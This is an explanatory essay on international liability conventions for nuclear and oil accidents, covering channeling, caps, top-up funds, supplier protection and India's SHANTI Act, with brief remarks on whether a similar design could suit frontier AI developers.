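# International Liability Conventions That Make One Private Operator Pay, and Whether the Design Suits Frontier AI

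## What does it mean to channel liability to one operator, and why did states choose it?

International liability conventions are treaties that settle in advance who pays when a hazardous industry injures people outside it, including people in other countries. The two best-developed families cover nuclear installations and oil tankers. The operator of a nuclear installation pays for nuclear damage under the Paris Convention of 1960, which covers mainly Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open worldwide. The shipowner pays for oil pollution under the Civil Liability Convention (CLC), which states negotiated after the *Torrey Canyon* tanker spill of 1967. Lawyers call this channeling, because the treaty directs all liability for an accident to one party named beforehand. That party must carry insurance and pay even if nobody proves it was at fault, usually up to a fixed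 maximum. If its money runs out, states or the industry may add more.

### The victim in another country

Suppose a reactor accident in one country contaminates pasture in the next, and a dairy farmer there can no longer sell her milk. One company ran the reactor, another designed it, and dozens more supplied fuel, valves, software and maintenance. Under ordinary law, she has to work out which of these firms caused the release and, in many legal systems, prove that the firm was careless. She also has to find a court that will hear her case, and then collect the money in a country where the firm has assets.

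INLEX's *Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a paper by an expert group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, traces how such a claim would proceed with and without a treaty. Without one, the farmer may be able to sue in several countries. European Union rules, for instance, let a victim sue where the defendant is based, where it acted or where the harm occurred. A victim who faces several possible defendants often has little choice but to sue them all. The court must then decide which country's law applies. Most countries look to the law of the place where the accident or the damage occurred, but American courts weigh a range of connections, and the result is predictable only in simple cases. Even if the farmer wins, a court in the operator's country may decline to enforce the judgment. Some states enforce foreign judgments only under a treaty, and others only if the foreign state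 would enforce theirs.

A government that owns a reactor may claim state immunity, the rule that one state's courts do not judge another state's sovereign acts. After the Chernobyl accident, German courts refused to treat the Soviet Union as immune, reasoning that a private firm could have produced electricity in the same way. Courts elsewhere could have decided differently. Under the Paris and Vienna Conventions, a state that operates a reactor cannot claim immunity from suit.

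INLEX concedes that ordinary law has one advantage for the farmer, who can choose her court and sue every firm with money. That advantage shrinks when thousands of people in several countries have claims against the same limited assets. Those who sue first may recover everything and leave nothing for the rest, as would happen among a bankrupt company's creditors if no single court collected and divided its remaining assets. National law cannot fix this because no state can bind another state's courts.

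### The parts of the design

The treaties answer the farmer's difficulties with a set of rules that depend on one another. Strict liability means she does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, which is the hardest part of her claim, though she must still prove her damage and show that the accident caused it. The Nuclear Energy Agency, the nuclear body of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, published the official commentary on the Paris Convention, in the version governments approved in 1982, in *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1989). In that commentary, governments gave two reasons for not requiring proof of fault. The activity is especially dangerous, and negligence is difficult to prove in so complex a technology. The agency's revised commentary, *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), gives another reason, which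 is that people in charge of an installation can take precautions while potential victims cannot protect themselves. Strict liability alone would leave the operator worse off, because it gives up the defence that it did nothing wrong, but the other rules give it something in return.

Channeling lets victims know whom to sue without reconstructing the accident. The public authority designates or recognises the operator, normally the licence holder, and the court must accept that designation. The nuclear treaties use legal channeling, under which victims have no claim against anyone else, even if a supplier's defective part caused the accident. The United States divides the cost in a similar way through economic channeling. Other firms can still be liable in law, but the operator's insurance and indemnity cover their liability. Legal channeling protects suppliers from victims' claims and makes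 it simpler for victims to sue, but it also prevents them from suing companies that may be richer than the operator.

Governments chose legal channeling for two reasons, to avoid long cross-actions between companies and to make better use of limited insurance. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 1982 commentary puts avoiding cross-actions first, while the revised text puts insurance first. Insurers can commit only so much money to nuclear risks. If every builder and component maker needed its own policy for the same accident, insurers would spread that money over many overlapping policies, at greater cost and with no more money for victims. For the same reason, the operator generally cannot recover from a supplier what it has paid out, because suppliers would then need insurance against such claims.

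The cap fixes the most that the operator must pay for one accident. It helps industry because investors and insurers can put a number on the worst case, but it disadvantages victims, as the drafters knew. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, they considered lifting the cap where the operator was at fault and decided against it. Because there was so little experience of running reactors, they feared that courts would find gross negligence hard to define and would interpret it too broadly. They also thought that unlimited liability could ruin an operator without producing the money to pay for the damage. Under the 1982 text, the cap applies even if the operator caused the damage on purpose.

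The second of their arguments has some force. An operator worth one billion cannot pay a judgment for ten billion. But the victims could still collect the one billion, and a cap set below what the operator owns leaves part of that money with its shareholders. The argument therefore supports a limit on how much insurance a state can demand much more strongly than it supports a limit on what the operator owes.

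Later practice shows that channeling and compulsory insurance can work without a cap on liability. Some parties to the Paris Convention have made their operators' liability unlimited while still requiring only a limited amount of insurance. Since the 2004 amendments, the treaty's liability amount, 700 million euros for an ordinary installation, has been a minimum.

Compulsory insurance makes victims less dependent on the operator's own solvency. The operator must hold insurance or another financial guarantee up to a set amount, and may use that money only to compensate nuclear damage. An insurer must give the authorities at least two months' notice before cancelling. If the cover fails, for example because the insurer goes bankrupt, the state where the installation stands must make up the shortfall, up to the amount the treaty sets. The operator pays premiums but gains a market for insurance,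 because common rules across borders let national insurance pools share risks that none of them could carry alone.

Top-up funds pay claims above the liable party's share. For nuclear accidents, states provide the money under a supplementary treaty to the Paris Convention, signed in Brussels in 1963, and under the 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC). For oil spills, companies that receive oil carried by sea provide it under the Fund Convention. Victims get more than the operator or shipowner could insure, which makes the cap on the liable party's share somewhat easier to defend politically.

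Time limits on claims are an open compromise between victims and insurers. Cancer may appear decades after exposure to radiation, and by then it is hard to show whether the accident caused it. Insurers do not want to hold reserves for decades against claims of unknown size. The 1982 version of the Paris Convention generally gave victims ten years from the accident to sue. The amended treaty gives them thirty years for death or injury and ten for other losses, with some room for states to set a shorter period that runs from the discovery of the damage. The extension helps people who fall ill late, but a victim whose cancer appears after thirty years normally still cannot sue.

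The last rule gives the courts of one state, generally the state where the accident happened, sole power to hear the claims. One court can share out the money fairly, and it must treat foreign victims like its own citizens. Courts in the other member states must enforce its judgments without reopening the merits. The operator avoids parallel lawsuits under different laws. However, the farmer may have to sue abroad in a foreign language, which INLEX notes legal scholars have criticized. The rule also binds only states that have joined the treaty, so a victim in a country outside it can still go to her own courts. The more states stay out, the less useful it is to concentrate claims in one court.

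### Treaties that make the state pay

All of these treaties concern civil liability. States agree on the rules and give them effect in national law, and private victims then bring claims in national courts, usually against a company. In one field, space, states chose to be liable themselves. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state must pay for damage done on the ground or to aircraft in flight by a space object that it launches or that is launched from its territory. The state is liable regardless of fault and without a cap, even if a private company built and flew the rocket. An injured person does not need to sue, because her government can present the claim to the launching state through diplomatic channels.

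Making a state liable helps the victim because a state is easier to find than a subsidiary and less likely to go bankrupt. But under the treaty's procedure, her compensation depends on whether her own government chooses to pursue her claim, and it may have other diplomatic priorities.

Outside space law, states have been reluctant to insure private industry in this way. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state is responsible only if it breaches an international duty, and its duty to prevent cross-border harm requires only reasonable care. If a government supervised a reactor properly and the reactor fails anyway, the government has broken no rule, and a farmer across the border has no claim against it. Civil liability treaties fill that gap by making private operators pay, but they do not replace the older law. The parties to the Paris Convention preserved, in an annex, any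 claims states may have against each other under international law, and the Nuclear Energy Agency confirms in its commentary that the operator's exclusive liability does not affect these rules.

In 1978 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, began looking for a general rule on liability for cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Many states opposed strict liability for themselves, and the work shifted toward private operators and insurance. In 2006 the Commission finished a set of principles on the allocation of loss, which say that a state should ensure victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. The state should allow claims without proof of fault, open its courts to foreigners on equal terms, and ensure that operators carry insurance or that a fund exists. The Commission accepted that "adequate" compensation may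 be less than the victim's whole loss, provided that the award is not arbitrary or grossly out of proportion to the damage.

The principles are not a treaty, so they bind no one and raise no money. They largely restate the rules of the nuclear and oil conventions for any dangerous activity, and they are better evidence of what lawyers consider good practice than of what states will accept. A state that wants an enforceable right for its citizens abroad still needs a convention for the industry concerned.

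### The bargain behind the Paris Convention

Western European governments negotiated the first of these treaties in the late 1950s, when nuclear power was a young industry. In the preamble, they said they wanted to ensure fair compensation for victims without hindering the peaceful development of nuclear energy. The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes the same two aims to the drafters in its current summary, *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy*.

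The case for a special regime was that ordinary law served both victims and firms badly. Victims would struggle to establish which of several firms was liable, and the firm they identified would face unlimited liability that it could not fully insure. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, governments had to reconcile the fullest possible compensation for victims with a limit on the operator's liability and an exemption for everyone else. The official case is that operators would find it very hard to get cover for losses greater than any yet known, and that separate insurance for every supplier would waste money. Accounts of this period often go further than this official case and claim that suppliers and insurers refused to enter the nuclear market without limits on liability.

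Safety became a stated aim later. The introduction to the 1982 commentary treats liability as a matter of compensation and burdens on industry. In the revised version, which the parties adopted in 2016, the Nuclear Energy Agency adds that operators are best placed to keep their installations safe and should take full responsibility when safety fails. This supports making the operator the liable party, but it is harder to reconcile with a cap, under which the operator pays for only part of the damage from a very large accident.

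Governments also limited the regime to exceptional risks, where the possible loss was more than ordinary liability law and insurance could manage, and left the rest of the nuclear sector outside it. For example, finished radioisotopes for hospitals and factories stay under ordinary law once they have left the nuclear installation, because a catastrophe is unlikely and insurers cover them in the normal course of business.

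Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, may meet that test too. A small number of developers train such models, so a treaty could name a liable party without having to reach thousands of firms. The worst outcomes people fear, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or the release of a pathogen, could cost far more than a developer owns or an insurer would cover. A model trained in one country can also do harm in many others within hours, which would leave its victims with the farmer's questions about whom to sue, where, and under which law. The comparison is weakest on the question of control. The nuclear treaties start from a licensed operator in charge of a fixed site, whereas an AI model may pass from its developer to a cloud company, to a business that builds a product on it, and to a user, and any of them might be in control when the damage occurs.

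## How do the nuclear conventions divide the bill for an accident?

Suppose the dairy farmer's country and the reactor's country have both joined the Paris Convention. Her claim follows the text as amended in 2004, which appears in full in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005). The treaty applies to a nuclear incident, meaning any occurrence, or series of occurrences with the same origin, that causes nuclear damage, so the release need not be accidental or unusual. The treaty's amounts apply to each incident. If a reactor leaks, stops and leaks again because of a single fault, the Nuclear Energy Agency counts both leaks as one incident in its commentary, so the victims of both share one sum.

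A near miss is not an incident under the Paris Convention, but authorities who evacuate a town because of a grave and imminent threat can still claim the reasonable cost.

The farmer sues the designated operator. Where one company runs several reactors on a site, the state may treat them as a single installation, so the farmer need not prove which reactor leaked and the company can insure the site as a whole. The operator owes nothing under the treaty for damage to the plant itself or to other plants and equipment on the site. Owners and contractors can build that risk into their prices, and the exclusion keeps their claims from using up insurance money meant for people off the site.

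### When the material changes hands

Nuclear fuel, like an AI model, passes from one company to another, and the treaty sets out who is liable at each handover. The sender is liable at first, because it packs the material and must meet the safety rules for transport. Liability moves to the receiving operator at the point set in a written contract or, if the contract sets none, when the receiver takes charge of the material. If a lorry crashes on the way, the victim can sue the sender, and the sender has to prove that liability had already passed to another operator.

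The drafters wanted someone inside the treaty area to be liable at every stage. When fuel goes to a country outside the treaty, the sender remains liable until it is unloaded there. When fuel comes from such a country, the operator that agreed in writing to receive it is liable from the moment it is loaded. If the material is lost, stolen or abandoned, the operator whose installation it last left remains liable unless another operator has since assumed liability.

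An operator may take over liability for a shipment only if it has a direct economic interest in that shipment. The Nuclear Energy Agency explains that without this rule, an operator in a country with low liability amounts could accept liability for a shipment between two other companies merely to save on premiums. After a serious accident, that operator's government might have to add public money for a shipment from which neither the government nor the operator had gained anything. A transport company can take the operator's place only if it asks to, the operator consents, the authority approves and the required insurance is in place.

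If several operators are liable for the same damage, victims can claim against any or all of them, but no operator pays more than its own limit. For consignments on the same ship or lorry, the highest of the operators' limits applies to the whole load, rather than the sum of their limits.

All these rules depend on a consignment being in one place at a time, so that a court can work out who had charge of it. Copies of an AI model can run in many places at once, so an AI treaty could not use the rules unchanged.

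### War, terrorism and earthquakes

The operator is not liable if an incident is directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. The Nuclear Energy Agency's reason is that such events are the responsibility of the state as a whole. The agency does not extend the exception to terrorism, whatever the scale of the attack. The operator must therefore compensate the farmer if terrorists blow up part of a reactor, but not if an army shells it in a war. After the shelling, ordinary law may still allow her a claim against an individual who meant to cause the damage, but she is unlikely to collect much. She also can't receive the states' top-up money, because it covers only damage for which an operator is liable.

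The earlier text also excused the operator after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", though Germany and Austria reserved the right to hold their own operators liable even then. The amended list of exceptions no longer includes natural disasters, and the Nuclear Energy Agency confirms that an operator cannot plead an act of God.

The older rule survives in an annex to the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (CSC), whose official keeper is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The annex applies to countries that belong to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention. It excuses the operator if an exceptional natural disaster causes the damage, unless the law of the country where the installation stands provides otherwise. An earthquake that wrecks a reactor could therefore leave the farmer with a full claim under one treaty and none under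 the other.

National law may also let a court reduce or refuse a victim's compensation if the operator proves that the victim's own gross negligence or deliberate act caused their damage. This does not affect other victims' claims.

### Which court decides

The country where the incident happened must send every claim to just one of its courts. The main reason, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency, is that a single court can keep total compensation within the operator's liability limit. A victim's own government can bring the case for her if she consents, which makes it somewhat easier to litigate abroad.

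If a lorry carrying nuclear material crashes in another country that has joined the treaty, that country's courts hear the claims, but the law of the operator's home country sets the amount of the operator's liability. A country on the route can therefore require a higher amount before it lets the shipment through, up to what it imposes on its own operators. It cannot do so where international law already gives a ship or aircraft the right to pass.

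If an accident happens in a country's exclusive economic zone, the band of sea where it controls natural resources, that country's courts hear the claims, provided it gave notice of the zone in advance. If the accident happens on the high seas, or nobody can establish where it happened, the courts of the operator's country hear them. If courts in several countries would still have jurisdiction, the European Nuclear Energy Tribunal chooses the country most closely related to the incident and most affected by it.

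### Three layers of money

States that have also joined the Brussels Supplementary Convention add two layers of public money above the operator's minimum liability of 700 million euros. Suppose an accident causes two billion euros of damage within these states, and the country where it happens limits its operator's liability to that minimum.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
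| First €700 million | The operator, through insurance or other financial security | €700 million |
| €700 million to €1.2 billion | The state where the installation stands | €500 million |
| €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion | All parties to the Brussels convention together | €300 million |
| Above €1.5 billion | Nobody, unless national law provides more | €500 million |

A quarter of the damage remains unpaid. If the authorities cut every claim by the same proportion, a farmer who lost 40,000 euros would receive 30,000. But the treaty calls only for "equitable criteria", and the states agree that these may put deaths and injuries first, in which case the farmer could receive less. Interest and legal costs are paid in addition to all these amounts.

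A country may set its operator's amount higher, but up to 1.2 billion euros this only moves the cost from the taxpayer to the operator. If the country requires one billion, for example, the operator pays 300 million more, the state's layer shrinks to 200 million, and the total available to victims stays at 1.5 billion.

Unlimited liability does help if the operator has assets left. *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), by the World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, names Germany and Switzerland among the few countries that do not limit what their operators owe. In the example, an operator with unlimited liability would still owe the last 500 million. The other states' joint contribution falls due once compensation reaches the total of the first two layers, so they could not withhold it while the victims pursued the operator's assets.

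The Brussels convention splits 35% of the joint layer according to each state's share of the parties' combined economic output, and the other 65% according to its share of their reactors' thermal power, the heat they produce. A state with 20% of the output and 30% of the reactor power would owe 0.35 × 20% + 0.65 × 30%, or 26.5%, which is 79.5 million of the 300 million euros. A state with the same output and no reactors would owe 21 million. States thus pay mainly for the risk they create. When a new state joins, its contribution enlarges the fund and doesn't reduce what the others owe.

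These upper layers cover damage in countries that have joined the Brussels convention and in certain sea areas connected with them. A victim in a country that has joined only the Paris Convention can share in the first layer but not the other two.

### The insurance and the state behind it

Under the treaty, the public authority decides the type and terms of the operator's financial security. The operator may use an insurance policy, a guarantee, its own liquid assets or a combination of these with a state guarantee. The authority must make sure the policy would pay. The Nuclear Energy Agency warns in particular against clauses that let an insurer withdraw cover because the operator missed a premium. Insurers usually cover an installation for a fixed period, so one accident could use up the money meant for the next. The operator, the insurer or the state then has to restore the cover.

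For international transport, the treaty requires the operator to give the carrier a certificate issued by the insurer or guarantor, which the carrier can show in each country on the route. It lists the operator's name and address, the material and journey covered, and the amount, type and duration of the security. The authority adds a statement that the named company is an operator under the treaty. The insurer cannot dispute the certificate's details about the operator or the cover, and cannot cancel the cover during the journey.

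The state's duty to step in when cover fails can be expensive. If the insurer in the two-billion-euro example goes bankrupt after paying 300 million, the state where the reactor stands must supply the missing 400 million of the first layer and then its own 500 million. It therefore pays 900 million before its share of the joint layer, and the total available to victims remains 1.5 billion.

The state also covers the gap when it sets a lower amount for an installation that poses less danger. For example, it may limit the liability of a small research reactor's operator to 70 million euros, but must then provide up to another 630 million if the damage exceeds that limit. The lowest permitted amount for shipments is 80 million. Where an operator's liability is unlimited, the state must make up for missing insurance only up to 700 million.

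### The Vienna Convention and the CSC

The Vienna Convention of 1963 has the same basic structure but provides far less money. According to WNTI, its minimum liability is five million US dollars, measured by the dollar's gold value on 29 April 1963. The convention has no top-up fund.

In 1997, governments adopted the CSC and a protocol to the Vienna Convention, both of which set a minimum of 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, in compensation. The IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* puts that at 349 million euros in August 2006, about half the Paris minimum. The state must ensure that the money is available, but the operator need not supply all of it. Under the CSC's annex, a state can limit the operator's liability to 150 million SDRs if it provides the rest from public funds. A state that runs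 a reactor does not have to insure its liability as operator.

The CSC adds an international fund to this national layer. A country can join the CSC if it belongs to the Paris or Vienna Convention, or if its national law meets the standards in the CSC's annex. A separate clause accommodates the United States, which uses economic channeling.

The IAEA estimated that, if enough states joined, the fund could provide about 300 million SDRs more, bringing the two layers together to about 600 million SDRs, or 698 million euros at the 2006 rate. That is almost what the Paris Convention requires from the operator alone. After the two-billion-euro accident, about 1.3 billion euros would remain unpaid, unless the state had provided more than the minimum.

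### How the CSC calculates a state's contribution

The fund has no standing pool of money. After an accident, the country whose courts have jurisdiction asks the other members to pay what the victims actually need, once the damage exceeds the national layer. Each state pays 300 SDRs for every megawatt of thermal power in its reactors, plus a share of an extra sum equal to 10% of what all the states owe for their reactors. The members divide this extra sum in proportion to their United Nations assessment rates, the percentages that determine what each country pays toward the UN budget. If $P_i$ is a state's reactor power in thermal megawatts and $u_i$ its UN rate, its contribution is

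$$C_i = 300P_i + 0.1 \times \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j} \times \sum_j 300P_j$$

Suppose a state has 100,000 megawatts and a UN rate of 6%, and the members together have 600,000 megawatts and UN rates that add up to 40%.

1. For its own reactors, the state owes 100,000 × 300, or 30 million SDRs.
2. All members together owe 180 million SDRs for their reactors, so the extra sum is 18 million.
3. The state's share of the extra sum is 6/40, or 2.7 million SDRs. Its contribution comes to 32.7 million, out of a fund of 198 million.
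4. A ceiling then applies. Unless the accident happened at one of its own installations, a state pays no more than its UN rate plus eight percentage points of the total. Here that is 14% of 198 million, so the state pays 27.7 million SDRs.

The ceiling rises gradually once the members' combined reactor power reaches 625,000 megawatts. Under the contribution rules, other states do not make up the missing five million SDRs, so the fund shrinks by that amount. A country with no reactors and the lowest UN rate pays nothing. Contributions based on reactor power make up ten elevenths of the total before ceilings, so nuclear countries pay most of the cost, as the IAEA also points out.

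Under this formula, the fund's size depends on which states join. The CSC needed at least five states with a combined 400,000 megawatts to come into force. At that size, full contributions total only 132 million SDRs. To reach the IAEA's 300 million, the members would need about 909,000 megawatts, or more if some of them reached the ceiling.

### The half reserved for victims abroad

The CSC divides its international fund into two halves. Victims at home and abroad can both claim from the first half. The second half covers only damage outside the country where the installation stands, and only to the extent that the first half has not covered it. If all the damage is domestic, victims can therefore use only half of the fund. The IAEA says the rule shows how much importance governments attach to cross-border damage. The rule also gives countries without reactors a reason to join, since their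 citizens are likely to be the foreign victims.

A state can avoid the division if, before the accident, it guarantees at least 600 million SDRs of its own for domestic and foreign victims alike. The whole international fund is then open to both groups. The rule rewards a country for providing more money itself. Its foreign victims lose their reserved half of the fund but gain from the larger national layer.

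The CSC also gives fault a limited role by letting the country where the installation stands pass a law to recover public money from an operator whose fault caused the damage. This does not affect the farmer's compensation, but the operator could face a bill from its own government after the victims' claims against it have reached the cap. The Brussels convention protects operators more. States that have paid under it can recover money only from those the operator itself could pursue, namely an individual who intended the damage or a company that agreed to such recovery by contract.

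### How the amounts rose

The sums set in the 1960s were much smaller than the current ones. The IAEA described the 1997 figure of 300 million SDRs as a major increase on the minimum in both the Paris and the Vienna Conventions. States in the Paris system had already discussed higher amounts, and in 1990 the Nuclear Energy Agency's governing committee recommended that they raise their operators' liability and bring the national figures closer together. On 12 February 2004, the parties agreed on 700 million euros for the operator and 1.5 billion in total.

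Those figures took almost 18 years to become binding. In March 2020, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Brussels Supplementary Convention* (2020) still listed the 1982 version as in force. The parties agreed to deposit their ratifications together in December 2021, according to the University of Oregon's treaty database, and both 2004 protocols took effect on 1 January 2022. By then, one of the new rules had already expired. It had let states that joined the Paris Convention after 1 January 1999 use a lower figure of 350 million euros until February 2009, five years after the protocol's adoption.

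Neither the Paris nor the Brussels amounts rise automatically with prices. The Paris parties must consult every five years on whether to increase their operators' liability, but all of them must agree to any amendment and two thirds must then ratify it. Under the Brussels convention, every party must ratify a change before it takes effect. The CSC has a simplified procedure for amending its amounts, but a single negative vote blocks a proposal, and all members must accept it within three years. Compensation for an accident in 2026 would therefore come from sums that governments chose in 1997 or 2004, while repairs would be charged at 2026 prices.

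## Should the companies that supply the operator be protected from claims?

Suppose investigators trace the accident that ruined the dairy farmer's pasture to a cracked valve. The valve's manufacturer is richer than the operator, and part of the farmer's loss is still unpaid. Under the Paris Convention, she cannot sue the manufacturer, and the operator can recover its payments from the manufacturer only if a contract allows it. Governments accepted that legal channeling could protect the firm at fault because they expected victims and the industry to gain more than they lost from it.

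### The case for protecting suppliers

The strongest argument for protecting suppliers is that it makes more insurance money available to victims. Suppose insurers will risk at most one billion euros on a single reactor site. If the operator and its four main suppliers each need a policy, each might get 200 million euros of cover. If an accident is the fault of one supplier alone, such as the valve maker, victims can collect 200 million from that supplier's insurer and another 200 million from the operator's, because the operator is strictly liable. They can't collect the other 600 million, because it covers companies that aren't liable. If only the operator can be liable, insurers can commit the full billion to its policy.

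Suppliers also have to be willing to sell. A valve maker might earn a few hundred thousand euros on an order and risk billions in claims. It could refuse the order, raise its price, or sell through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Victims would gain little from suing the subsidiary, so keeping suppliers liable doesn't guarantee that anyone can collect.

The convenience of having one defendant is a weaker reason to bar claims against suppliers. Strict liability already lets the farmer sue the operator without proving fault, and she would lose nothing if she could also sue the valve maker for whatever the operator failed to pay. A treaty could require the same court to hear both claims.

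### The American and Austrian alternatives

In the United States, the farmer could sue the valve maker, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 left in place the state laws under which a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. If she won, the operator's insurance and indemnity would pay her. INLEX explains that the CSC has a special clause for the American law because that law is older than the Paris and Vienna Conventions.

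Under economic channeling, the American approach, a victim can choose which companies to sue and may be able to make a valve maker explain in court how it tested the part. But the money comes from the same layers of insurance whichever company she sues, and the overall limit on liability protects suppliers as well as the operator. Economic channeling therefore does little to address the worry that suppliers will become careless, since others pay the damages the valve maker owes.

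Austria, which has a research reactor but no nuclear power plants, went further. It has not joined the nuclear conventions, and its Atomic Liability Act of 1999 makes the operator liable without proof of fault and without a cap. Under the Act, victims also keep their claims against other companies, including manufacturers. People who suffer damage in Austria can rely on Austrian law even when the reactor is abroad.

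For a farmer living downwind of a foreign reactor, Austria's rules look much better than those of the Paris Convention. But countries in the nuclear conventions have reason to refuse to enforce an Austrian judgment against a supplier, because their own rules allow no such claim. The farmer might recover only from the supplier's assets in Austria or another country outside the conventions. Austria gives up little by allowing these claims, because it has no nuclear power industry that needs foreign vendors.

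### Would a protected supplier be less careful?

The main economic objection to legal channeling is that a valve maker that never faces a claim has less reason to pay for better steel or another round of tests. According to The Telegraph's *SC lens on private role in nuclear projects, petition raises safety concerns*, opponents of India's new nuclear law are making the same argument in court, saying its exemption for suppliers will encourage manufacturers to "cut corners in safety to maximise profits".

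Suppose a valve maker could run extra tests that cost one million euros and lower the chance of an accident over the reactor's life by one in a thousand. The accident would do five billion euros of damage off the site, so the tests would prevent an expected loss of five million euros and are worth doing. A valve maker that had to pay for the damage would run them, but one protected from claims would do so only if the operator paid for them.

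Defenders of channeling reply that the operator will pay for the testing and can require it in the contract. An operator liable for the whole five billion euros should be willing to spend up to five million on testing. But if its liability is capped at 700 million, testing reduces its expected liability by only 700,000 euros, which is less than the tests cost. In this example, the tests don't get done because channeling is combined with a cap. An operator with unlimited liability and enough money would buy them, and a supplier liable for the full damage would run them without being asked.

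The calculation leaves out the value of the operator's own plant. Ajit Kumar Mohanty, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, puts the cost of new reactors at about 250 million rupees per megawatt in Rediff's *India eyes 30 GW private nuclear capacity by 2047* (2026), or about 250 billion rupees for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. India's new law caps the operator's liability for such a reactor at 15 billion rupees, about 6% of its construction cost. Because an accident could destroy the plant, the operator has strong reasons to insist on sound valves, whatever it might owe the neighbours. It has less reason to insist on equipment that protects only the neighbours, such as a filter that holds back radioactive material once the reactor is beyond repair.

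Contracts also depend on what the operator can check. It can demand test certificates, but it can't watch every weld, and a hidden flaw may appear decades later, after the supplier has closed. The treaties allow a supplier to promise to repay the operator if a part it supplied causes an accident, but a reactor vendor with few competitors may refuse.

Regulators can make up for some of this by inspecting designs and factories. India's draft rules, for example, would allow a foreign reactor design to be licensed only if the regulator in its country of origin has approved it and a reactor of that design is already operating somewhere (World Nuclear News, *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, 2026). Indian authorities would learn a good deal about the design from this check, but much less about whether a factory made a particular valve correctly.

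Reputation probably matters most to the large vendors. Only a few companies sell complete reactors, and buyers would know which of them built the one that failed. A valve maker is less visible and may earn most of its money outside the nuclear business. A supplier's concern for its reputation also doesn't compensate people harmed by an accident.

The remaining reply is to give the operator a limited right of recourse, so that the company at fault ultimately pays while victims still deal with one defendant. This does less for safety than one might expect. If the operator pays 700 million euros and recovers all of it from the valve maker, the two companies together still lose only 700 million, so the tests are still worth only 700,000 euros to them. Recourse does help when the supplier knows about a weakness that the operator cannot detect, because the supplier then bears the loss. However,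 suppliers would again need separate insurance, which governments wanted to avoid.

If an AI treaty named the developer as the operator, cloud companies and chipmakers could be suppliers in the same position as the valve maker. Some of them are far richer than the developers they supply, so protecting them from claims would put a lot of money out of victims' reach.

### India's attempt to keep suppliers liable

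India tried to combine channeling with a right of recourse for defective equipment because of a chemical accident. In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal owned by the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Indian government accepted a settlement of 470 million dollars, which many survivors considered far too low. In June 2010, while Parliament was considering a nuclear liability bill, a court sentenced seven Indian managers to two years in prison, and public anger returned.

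Indian law had also become stricter since Bhopal. After a gas leak in Delhi, the Supreme Court held in *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India* that a company in a hazardous industry has absolute and unlimited liability for accidents. A cap on nuclear liability was hard to reconcile with that principle.

The 2008 nuclear agreement with the United States opened India to foreign fuel and reactors. Vendors wanted the same protection they had elsewhere, but Parliament gave them only part of it in the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010. The Act made the operator liable without proof of fault, up to 1,500 crore rupees (15 billion) for a reactor.

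Section 17 let the operator recover its payments in three situations. As in the treaties, it could do so if a contract gave it that right, or from a person who meant to cause nuclear damage. Section 17(b) also allowed recovery when a supplier or its employee caused the accident, including by supplying equipment with "patent or latent defects". Section 46 preserved other legal proceedings against the operator. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, this let victims sue the operator for damages outside the Act. The Bharatiya Janata Party, then in opposition, joined the left-wing parties in resisting attempts to weaken sections 17(b) and 46.

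American and French reactor companies said section 17(b) made India an unattractive market, according to The Indian Express' *Why SHANTI Act's nuclear liability limits are under Supreme Court scrutiny*. Section 17(b) let the operator recover from suppliers only compensation it had paid, and the same Act capped that amount. Rules issued in 2011 also let contracts limit recourse to the value of the contract if that was lower. *SHANTI Act*, a note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, therefore overstates the suppliers' exposure when it describes it as open-ended.

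Section 46 was harder to insure against because the Act's cap did not apply to claims under other laws, and suppliers could not be certain that courts would block such claims against them. Some foreign vendors stayed out, but Rosatom, the Russian state company, continued to build reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. A state-owned vendor, unlike a private one, can rely on its government if a claim threatens to ruin it.

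In January 2015, Narendra Modi's government tried to reassure vendors without changing the Act, and President Obama announced a "breakthrough understanding" with India. India's foreign ministry published answers to frequently asked questions that read both provisions narrowly, but its reading did not bind the courts, so vendors still had no firm protection. An insurance pool to cover operators and suppliers followed the same year. According to *Back in Play*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the pool attracted little interest because companies disliked the cost of the insurance and remained exposed to liability.

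### The SHANTI Act of 2025

A decade later, the Modi government replaced the 2010 law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. It introduced the bill on 15 December 2025. Both houses approved it within three days, and the president signed it on 20 December, as World Nuclear News reported in *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process*. The Act allows private Indian companies to build, own and operate reactors, which only state-controlled companies could do before.

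The operator loses its right of recourse for defective equipment. *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, Toppo's (2025) summary for the research institute PRS, confirms that the other two grounds remain. Section 46 has also been removed. The Wire reports that a new section bars civil courts from hearing matters assigned to the government or to the Act's claims bodies. The drafters also dropped a proviso that kept compensation under the nuclear law from reducing what the operator owed under other laws.

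The single cap for reactors gives way to a scale based on thermal power, which Norton Rose Fulbright sets out as follows.

| Installation | Operator's cap, in crore rupees |
|---|---|
| Reactor above 3,600 MW | 3,000 |
| Reactor above 1,500 and up to 3,600 MW | 1,500 |
| Reactor above 750 and up to 1,500 MW | 750 |
| Reactor above 150 and up to 750 MW | 300 |
| Reactor up to 150 MW, most fuel facilities, and transport | 100 |

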